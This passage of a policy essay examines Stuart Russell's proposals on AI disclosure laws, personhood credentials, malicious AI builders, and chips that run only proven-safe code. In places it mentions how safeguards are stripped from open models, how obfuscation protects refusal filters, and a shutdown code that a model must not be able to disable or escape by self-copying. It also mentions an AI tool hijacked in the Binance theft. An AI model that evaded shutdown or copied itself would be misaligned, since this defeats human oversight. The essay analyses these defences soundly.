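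Later tests support him. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then say which was the person. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when Jones and Bergen instructed it to adopt a humanlike persona. Without the persona, the figure fell to 36 per cent.

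These participants knew that one of their two partners was a machine and were trying to identify it. Someone answering a message about a parcel isn't looking for a machine, so would probably do worse. But five minutes is short, and a fraud that runs for weeks gives the victim more chances to notice something odd. The drop to 36 per cent suggests that the most convincing impersonations happened when somebody had asked for one, so a law that punished only deliberate deception would still cover many of the worst cases.

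Russell also has an economic reason. He expects that many people will eventually earn their living from personal services, and he argues (page 124) that if being human is our main selling point to one another, it seems a bad idea to make imitation humans. People have an advantage in this work because they know what it is like to hit a thumb with a hammer or to love someone who doesn't love them back. But people are easily fooled by appearances, so a machine could win customers by seeming to have had such experiences.

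### Robots that look like people

Russell applies the same worry to lifelike robots, which he calls "a form of dishonesty" when companies sell them as products (page 125). He thinks they bypass conscious awareness and appeal directly to the emotions. Switching off and recycling a malfunctioning squat grey box would be fairly easy, he writes, even if it squawked that it didn't want to be switched off. It would be much harder with JiaJia or Geminoid DK, two robots built to look like real people. He also worries about babies and small children with robot carers that look human and seem to love them but don't.

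This is a good argument against humanoid robots, but it also exposes a weakness in the disclosure duty. Someone who hesitates to switch off JiaJia already knows that it is a robot. If the robot's appeal bypasses conscious awareness, disclosure will do little to counter it, and a baby cannot use the information at all.

The same goes for chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Russell told the senators that millions of people had come to rely on language models as their primary emotional contact, which left them vulnerable when a company updated the software. His source was a news report about users of Replika, an app that openly sells AI companions. They had fallen in love with something they knew was a program. The association's 2026 priorities, as listed by Stellar Moments, include a separate rule to prevent AI systems from making children emotionally dependent, which fits this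 problem better than disclosure does.

Russell's answer for robots is to change their shape (page 126). A horse's body is a good clue to how it will behave, and he thinks a robot's body should be equally informative. He suggests a standard form with four legs and two arms, like a centaur. He sees no good reason for a humanoid form, partly because two legs are less stable than four. Robot makers reply that stairs, doors and tools suit human bodies. They may be right about legs, but that does not justify lifelike skin and a face, because a two-legged machine with a blank visor can climb stairs without being mistaken for a person.

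### What the laws require

California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, is much narrower than the right Russell asks for. It applies only to someone who uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California and intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The aim must be to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the message in order to encourage a commercial sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

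These conditions leave large gaps. The law may not cover a bot that poses as a satisfied customer but makes only true statements about the product, because it doesn't deceive anyone about the content. Nor does it cover a bot that only pretends to be a lonely person's friend, since that bot isn't selling anything or seeking votes. The law also defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person, so if a worker approves each message before it goes out, the operator can argue that the account is not a bot.

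Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, and it requires no proof of bad intent. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into use under their own name. The notice must come by the first interaction, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

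The duty applies from 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026) confirmed in May. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Commission's guidelines will not be binding even once they are final, and that the EU's highest court will decide what Article 50 means.

That court may have to interpret the main exception, which Russell's absolute right would not have. A provider need not tell people they are dealing with AI if this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" in the circumstances. A company need not disclose, for example, that a chess program is a machine. But fraud and manipulation do the most damage to people who are not well-informed, observant or circumspect, at least when it happens. A voice assistant that seems obviously artificial to a judge of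 50 might not seem so to a widower of 85.

An absolute rule would also rule out some useful deceptions. The EU exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting crime, so police could use a chatbot that poses as a child to catch an abuser. Even Jones and Bergen's experiment would break an absolute rule, because its participants could not know in advance which partner was the machine, unless people could waive their right. A strong presumption in favour of disclosure, with a few written exceptions, would serve Russell's purposes better.

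Several American states have gone further than California did in 2019. In IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, a group of state legislators preparing for 2025 listed California, Minnesota and Utah as states with broadly similar transparency bills. According to Truyo's *AI Disclosure*, California's newer law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to give clear notice that the chatbot is not human. The main state laws differ in whom they cover and when they require notice.

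| Law | Who must disclose | When |
|---|---|---|
| Utah (2024, narrowed in 2025) | Businesses using generative AI with consumers | When a consumer clearly asks; licensed professionals must say so unprompted in high-risk cases |
| Maine (2025) | Businesses using chatbots in trade | When a reasonable consumer might think the chatbot is human |
| New York (November 2025) | Operators of AI companions | At the start, and every three hours of continued use |
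| California SB 243 (January 2026) | Operators of companion chatbots | When a reasonable person might think the chatbot is human; minors also get reminders every three hours |

Utah's general rule relies on consumers being suspicious enough to ask. New York's reminders suit people who know they are talking to a machine but may forget it after hours of conversation. Canada has not settled on a rule. In *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, the Government of Canada asks the public how it could help people know when they are interacting with AI.

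All these laws deal badly with mixed cases. A man on a dating site might copy every message from a chatbot and send it under his own name. The woman reading them is in a sense talking to both a person and a machine, although Russell's phrase "a person or a machine" implies that it must be one or the other. Article 50(1) covers only direct interaction, so it probably doesn't entitle her to know that a chatbot wrote the messages.

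### How people react when they know

The strongest evidence that disclosure matters comes from a sales experiment. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo, Siliang Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. When customers did not know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling them at the start of the call cut purchases by about 80 per cent. Customers who were told became curt and thought the bot was less knowledgeable and less caring.

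This result explains why voluntary disclosure won't work. Suppose two firms would each make 100 sales using bots that don't identify themselves. If one firm starts disclosing, it makes about 20 sales while its rival still makes 100. A law that binds both firms removes this disadvantage. Luo and colleagues also found that disclosing later in the call reduced the loss, which gives companies a reason to delay. The EU's rule on timing prevents them from doing so.

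A company is not entitled to override customers' wish to deal with a person by hiding that the seller is a bot, even if the bot would serve them just as well. Businesses could object that the customers were wrong because the bot did the job as well as a skilled human, but the study measured this by sales, which do not show whether buyers were better off. The customers' reaction also supports Russell's view that being human is a selling point. The size of the effect is less certain today, because customers with more experience of AI reacted less strongly even then, and people have since had years to get used to chatbots.

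In political persuasion, disclosure seems to make little difference. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos, Chen Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how much the messages persuaded people.

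One explanation is that an argument for paying college athletes is just as strong whoever writes it, while a customer on a sales call also has to trust the caller. The studies differ in other ways too, since one used live calls and measured purchases. If this explanation is right, disclosure should matter most when speakers cite their own experience as evidence. In a secret experiment that ended in 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum. In some, the AI posed as a trauma counsellor or a victim of sexual assault. Labelling those comments as machine-written would have shown readers that the claimed experience was false, without weakening the comments' other arguments.

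Disclosure does little to prevent the slow drift in public opinion that Russell feared chatbots could cause, because chatbot users already know they are talking to a machine.

### The free-speech objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, fought the early versions of California's bot law in 2018. It argued that people speak through bots, using them for poetry, satire and political protest, so a rule that every bot must identify itself compels human speech. It also worried about enforcement, because the original bill would have made platforms investigate reports of unlabelled bots, and the group expected users to report people they disagreed with. Someone wrongly accused would have to prove they were human, which might mean revealing their identity. The legislature removed the platforms' duty to investigate and added the narrow conditions on intent.

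The objection to compelled speech is weaker in commerce. American courts let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts to prevent deception, and "this is an automated system" is such a fact. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of the money they raised had gone to charity. But it added that a state could still make fundraisers disclose that they were professionals. A duty to disclose that a caller is a machine seems similar.

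Disclosure is harder to require for political bots, as the fate of Hawaii's deepfake disclaimer suggests. The Supreme Court has protected anonymous political leaflets since 1995. Supporters of disclosure can answer that a bot label doesn't reveal who runs the bot, so a dissident could run a labelled bot and stay anonymous. This is a good answer for people who comply, but it doesn't help a human whom a stranger accuses of being a bot. More people will face that accusation as models get better at sounding human.

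The duty also constrains honest operators more than criminals. A phishing gang that already risks prison for fraud will not add a notice to its messages. Once legitimate companies disclose their bots, a message without a notice may look more human than it should, just as an unlabelled fake video gains credibility when other fakes are labelled. Disclosure rules can still help a little against criminals. Under a rule like Article 50(1), an investigator still has to find the operator, but only has to prove that the system failed to inform people, not what the operator intended.

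### Proving who is human

Russell told the Senate that it "may also be necessary" to improve online standards for proving identity, to make it harder for criminals to impersonate specific individuals. In The Innovator, he cited a 2022 case in which someone posing as the mayor of Kyiv held video calls with several European politicians and fooled most of them. Russell called this a deepfake, but German journalists found that the video reused footage from a real interview, and two Russian pranksters claimed responsibility. A disclosure duty would not have applied, because the politicians were talking to people, but a reliable way to check that the calls came from the mayor's office would have stopped the impersonation.

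This limited use of identity checks takes away little anonymity, because a mayor or a bank wants others to know who is calling. But it doesn't stop bot armies, because their invented members don't impersonate real people or organizations. A website would have to check everyone's identity to stop bot armies.

South Korea tried this from 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular sites, and the next year the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule as a violation of free speech. Russell did not propose such a system, though a government that took his absolute right literally might be tempted to adopt one.

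*Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, proposes a gentler method. A government or other trusted body would give each person one digital credential. The holder could use cryptography to prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are, and websites could not link the same person's accounts. Each site could still limit each person to one account or a few.

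Such a scheme would make bot armies more expensive without eliminating them. If people sold the use of their credentials for $20 each (an invented price), an army of 10,000 accounts would cost $200,000, which a government could easily afford but a petty swindler could not. The credential would also prove only that a human opened the account, and that person could then let a chatbot take over the conversation. People without papers, or with good reason to fear the body that issues the credentials, could be shut out of ordinary conversation online.

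## The "Dr. Evil" problem: people who build unsafe AI on purpose

A gang that ignores a disclosure duty will ignore rules on safe design too. Russell calls this the "Dr. Evil" problem. In chapter 10 of *Human Compatible* (pages 253 and 254), he imagines that governments have learned how to require safe designs. He writes that such regulation might be painful for the software industry but would be "intolerable for Dr. Evil", who is plotting world domination in an underground bunker. Criminals, terrorists and rogue nations would have reasons to get round the rules so they could use intelligent machines to control weapons or commit crimes.

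Russell ended the slides for his lecture *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* by calling the problems of misuse and overuse "completely unsolved". In 2023 he suggested that building safety checks into computer chips might solve the Dr. Evil problem.

### When the plot fails

Russell thinks the greater danger from villains with AI is that they will fail, because they will lose control of badly designed machines. People usually worry instead that the villains will get what they want. Dr. Evil has skipped the safety work, given his machine a malicious objective and perhaps connected it to weapons. An extortionist at least wants the world to survive so that he can spend the money, but the machine he built to collect it may have no such goal.

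This argument works best for villains with limited aims. If a terrorist wants to kill as many people as possible, a successful plot is already a catastrophe. The argument also assumes a machine capable enough to escape its owner's control. With weaker AI, most of the damage comes from plots that succeed.

Russell's emphasis seems to have shifted, and two of his recent warnings cover plots that succeed. In an interview with Damian Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he described an attack on financial markets, cyberattacks on communications, a war or civil conflict, and a small engineered pandemic. He said that people using AI as a tool or AI systems themselves could start any of these, at a cost of several hundred billion dollars or more. In November 2026 he warned that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify,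 could within a year be as dangerous as weapons in billions of hands, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026).

With open models, Dr. Evil doesn't have to build his own AI system. In his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December, Russell called it "trivially easy" to remove these models' safeguards. He also repeated an estimate that Russia's 2016 disinformation campaign against the United States cost about $20 million and would now cost about $1,000. The $1,000 presumably covers producing the material, not getting people to read it.

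### A good machine with a bad owner

In chapter 9 of *Human Compatible*, Russell separately considers what a well-designed machine should do when its user wishes other people harm. He first rejects the idea of a machine that is loyal only to its owner (pages 215 to 217). His example is Robbie, a robot that fixes a clash in its owner Harriet's diary by delaying someone else's plane. He argues that making Harriet legally liable for Robbie's acts would not help, because a loyal and clever Robbie would make sure nobody found out. Robbie therefore has to count other people's preferences as well as hers.

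This raises the problem of people who enjoy others' suffering. In Russell's simplest model (pages 228 and 229), Alice's utility is her own well-being plus a caring factor *C* times Bob's. If Bob cares only about himself, a robot that maximises the sum of their utilities is maximising

Alice's well-being + (1 + *C*) × Bob's well-being.

If *C* is −0.5, the robot gives Bob's well-being half its normal weight, and if *C* is −2, it counts hurting Bob as a gain. Russell follows the economist John Harsanyi, who thought that a wish to harm others should count for nothing, so the robot treats a negative *C* as zero and gives Bob's well-being its full weight. Russell adds that envy and pride have roughly the same mathematical effect as sadism and are much more common, so this rule would also discard some of what ordinary people want.

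That seems an acceptable price. But it does nothing about Dr. Evil, who can build a machine that counts only his own preferences.

### Laws, guardian machines and a treaty

Russell first responds that laws are worth having even if some people break them, just as murder is illegal although murders happen. Still, he thinks Dr. Evil creates a serious policing problem, because the police are already losing to ordinary cybercrime. He cites a report that put the damage at about $600 billion a year and the number of victims at over two billion, or roughly $300 each.

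In January 2026 he also argued for making AI companies pay for the harm they cause, according to Stellar Moments. Companies would then need insurance, and insurers would insist on safety. This gives a company with assets a reason to be careful, including about whom it supplies, but it gives no such reason to a Dr. Evil, who would not buy insurance.

A more ambitious proposal, which Russell attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom among others, is to have beneficial superintelligent AI find and destroy malicious AI. Russell would use whatever tools exist, but he doesn't want this to be the main defence. He finds the image of people huddling in bunkers while superintelligences fight "hardly reassuring", even if some of them are on our side. That is a reason to dislike such a future, but it doesn't show that the defence would fail. Russell also says that any such defence should limit its effect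 on personal freedom, which suggests a better objection. A machine that caught every malicious program before it did damage would probably have to inspect everybody's computers, and Russell explains in his own chapter on the Stasi what a government could do with that access.

He would rather stop malicious AI earlier, starting with an international campaign against cybercrime and an expansion of the Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty from 2001. The treaty's members, now more than 70 countries, agree to outlaw the same computer crimes, preserve electronic evidence for one another and cooperate in investigations. Russell sees the campaign as a template for later efforts to prevent uncontrolled AI. He hopes it would also teach people that creating such AI is suicidal, like creating a pandemic organism. That could deter a villain who wants to survive, if he believes he would lose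 control of the AI.

The treaty is most useful when a criminal lives somewhere that is willing to arrest him. Russia, China and North Korea have not joined.

### Criminals and states

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify the large-scale harms of AI by whether one group is accountable for the technology, whether its members expected a major effect on society, whether they expected a substantial risk, and whether they intended harm. If they did intend harm, it is classed as state weaponisation if they were acting for a state and criminal weaponisation if they were not.

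Because the questions are about intentions, a Dr. Evil who loses control of his machine falls into the same category as one whose plot works. But the first case calls for ways to stop a runaway machine, and the second for ordinary protection against crime. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the classification scheme also doesn't explicitly consider the killing of all humanity.

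Critch and Russell suggest using program obfuscation against criminals. Suppose a company wants to release a tool that describes pictures in words, but doesn't want people to use it to track individuals. It can add a second program that checks each picture and refuses any with a person in it. A hacker might take the combined program apart and run the describing part alone. Obfuscation scrambles the combined program so that it gives the same answers but nobody can separate its parts. Hackers have eventually broken the improvised versions of this, and Critch and Russell concede that the versions with a firm basis in cryptography are still too slow to be practical. Obfuscation also only stops a criminal from altering someone else's tool, not from training his own.

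The same technique could hinder states that have no strong AI laboratories. Critch and Russell have much less to offer for more capable states. They suggest AI mediators to help countries reach agreements, and ways for several parties to share control of a powerful system, but they call the whole idea a long shot. Even a successful mediator might be unfair, because it could close a deal by offering one side terms that only look good, much as both parties to a bet expect to win.

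### A chip that refuses unsafe programs

In his December 2023 statement, Russell called for every copy of an open model to register itself and to contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. Someone who can remove a model's safeguards could presumably remove this code too. In November 2026 he was still calling for a shutdown code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself, and he admitted this would be difficult to build.

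Russell therefore focuses on hardware. He told the Senate in July 2023 that policing the spread of software seems "essentially impossible", because anyone can copy it for nothing, send it across the world and publish it anonymously. But only a few producers make high-end chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. US Representative Bill Foster similarly says in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* that "six or eight countries" control the choke points in chip production.

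Russell calls today's computers type A machines. They run any program not known to be malicious, so a new malicious program gets through until somebody identifies it. He wants to replace them with type B machines, which run only programs known to be safe.

The first version of the check could be a digital signature. An authorised software producer signs each program with a secret key, and the chip uses a matching public key to confirm the signature. If anyone alters the program, the signature no longer matches and the chip will not run it. Many web browsers already do something like this.

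The later version is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula described in 1997. Each program comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys some rule. Suppose the rule is that a program may read only its own 100 slots of memory, numbered 0 to 99. The chip works out what the rule requires of this program, which is that every slot number it uses lies in that range. It then checks line by line that the proof establishes this. Checking the proof is quick, even though finding it may take a great deal of work. If a criminal adds an instruction that reads slot 500, he can't supply a valid proof, because none exists.

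The chip checks the proof, so nobody needs to trust whoever wrote it. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, in *Provably safe systems* (2023), argue that this would hold even if the proof came from an AI that nobody understood, because no amount of intelligence makes it possible to prove a falsehood. According to The Decoder, their proposal also requires hardware that provably meets its specification. Otherwise, a faulty chip could accept a bad proof.

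Russell admits that the change would be "a huge lift" for governments, industry and users. Software companies could speed it up by releasing new versions that run only on type B machines. He has consulted hardware and security experts, and Stellar Moments quotes him as calling them "reasonably optimistic". He also expects the change to squeeze out ordinary malware. He told Whitworth that such chips were his best bet against unsafe AI, though hard to build.

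### What counts as safe

A signature shows who made a program, not whether it is safe. In his July 2023 testimony, Russell described a system for discovering medicines that researchers had easily repurposed to propose toxic compounds. A signature from the system's makers would still have been genuine. AI models are also harder to check, because a model is largely a file of numbers that an ordinary program loads. A chip that checked only the program would run a dangerous model as readily as a harmless one. If it checked the numbers too, somebody would have to sign the model again every time a university or a hobbyist retrained it.

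A proof needs an exact statement of what it must prove. In the same testimony, Russell said that nobody knows how to write a useful criterion that prohibits only the systems that pose an existential risk. More than two years later, in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he still said that "safe" is hard to define for AI, though fairly easy for an aeroplane.

His interim answer is to require proofs that a system will not cross narrower "red lines", such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information or defaming real people. Some of these suit a proof better than others. Self-copying happens inside a computer, so a mathematician could probably define it. Defamation is harder because it depends partly on whether a sentence is true, which a chip can't determine.

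No one knows how to prove such things about a large language model either. Stellar Moments reports Russell's suggestion that training a giant black box may not be a feasible way to build AI, because it doesn't support the guarantees people need. A strict type B machine would then refuse to run today's chatbots as well as Dr. Evil's software. Russell's plan to stop criminals would in practice ban the way companies now build AI, at least until they found something they could prove safe. Russell might welcome that, but the industry would fight it, and his plan depends on the industry to make the chips.

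Old chips would also stay in use. If every new chip had the check and owners scrapped a fifth of the remaining old ones each year (a hypothetical rate), about a third of the old chips would still be running after five years and a tenth after ten. Criminals would pay well for them. More efficient software would also let these chips run more capable AI.

The bad actor could also be the government in charge of the checks. If it controlled the list of approved signatures, it could refuse to approve an encrypted messaging app, and no computer in the country would run it. Russell replies that proofs need no central authority. Anyone can write one, and every chip checks it in the same way, so nobody has to apply for a licence.

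This is a good answer to the worry about who approves each program. But somebody still has to choose the rule the proofs must satisfy, and a government could choose one that only censored apps can meet. A country that makes its own chips could also leave the check out of the chips it keeps.

### How far the work has got

Proofs about ordinary software are becoming much easier to produce. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI's success rate at verifying programs had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. When AI had to write the program as well as the proof, it succeeded 82 per cent of the time in the programming language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. AI has become much better at mathematical proof since then. Tegmark's checking program was only 300 lines long, which supports Russell's assumption that a chip could do the checking.

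These proofs concern programs with exact specifications, so they don't solve the problem of defining safety. To get around this, Tegmark proposes having neural networks write verified programs, which people then use instead of the networks. This would suit type B machines well, but it is less clear how much of a chatbot's behavior such programs could reproduce.

Work on chips has more modest aims. The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require ways to check that advanced AI chips have not been smuggled to places such as China. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says representatives of the chip maker Nvidia told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,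 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Congress is considering the bill as part of its annual defence legislation, and a final text is expected in December 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that a House committee's version gives the government up to a year to impose the checks and allows it to rely on "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, reasonably objects that a smuggler who knows the date of an inspection can move the evidence. Even a perfect version would show only where a chip is, so it could miss a Dr. Evil who rents chips in an approved country.

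Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, propose something closer to Russell's plan. Their hardware would let a developer prove that a model had passed certain safety tests, without revealing its secrets. They hope this would allow wide access to AI with less misuse. Test results are weaker evidence of safety than a proof, but developers can produce them for the models they have now.

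### Attacks that get through

If the chips are years away and some villains will always avoid them, it makes sense to prepare for attacks that succeed. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, which would give institutions some time to adapt.

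Resilience works against attackers whatever chips they use and whichever government they work for. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack by a criminal, a state or a runaway machine. But resilience would not help in Russell's worst case, in which a machine leaves no survivors. Much of the disagreement is about how likely that case is. Governments could work on both resilience and chips, though they might neglect backups while they waited for perfect chips.

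A recent crime offers some evidence about the value of each response. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported that Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that Binance's AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

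The thieves therefore didn't need to build unsafe AI, because they could use their victim's. A stronger Budapest Convention would not have made North Korea arrest its own agents, though it might have helped other countries trace the money. A chip that checked signatures would presumably have run the tool, since it was Binance's own software. A proof that the tool could never release a password or approve a payment by itself might have helped. But Binance would have had to think of that rule beforehand, and could then have enforced it with ordinary access controls.

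Simpler precautions look more useful. For example, a limit of $100 million an hour on withdrawals would have stretched the theft over 63 hours and given staff time to notice, unless the thieves had also lifted the limit. According to Stellar Moments, Russell has also said that approval chains and waiting periods were designed for slow humans, and that people must rebuild them for machines that decide in milliseconds.
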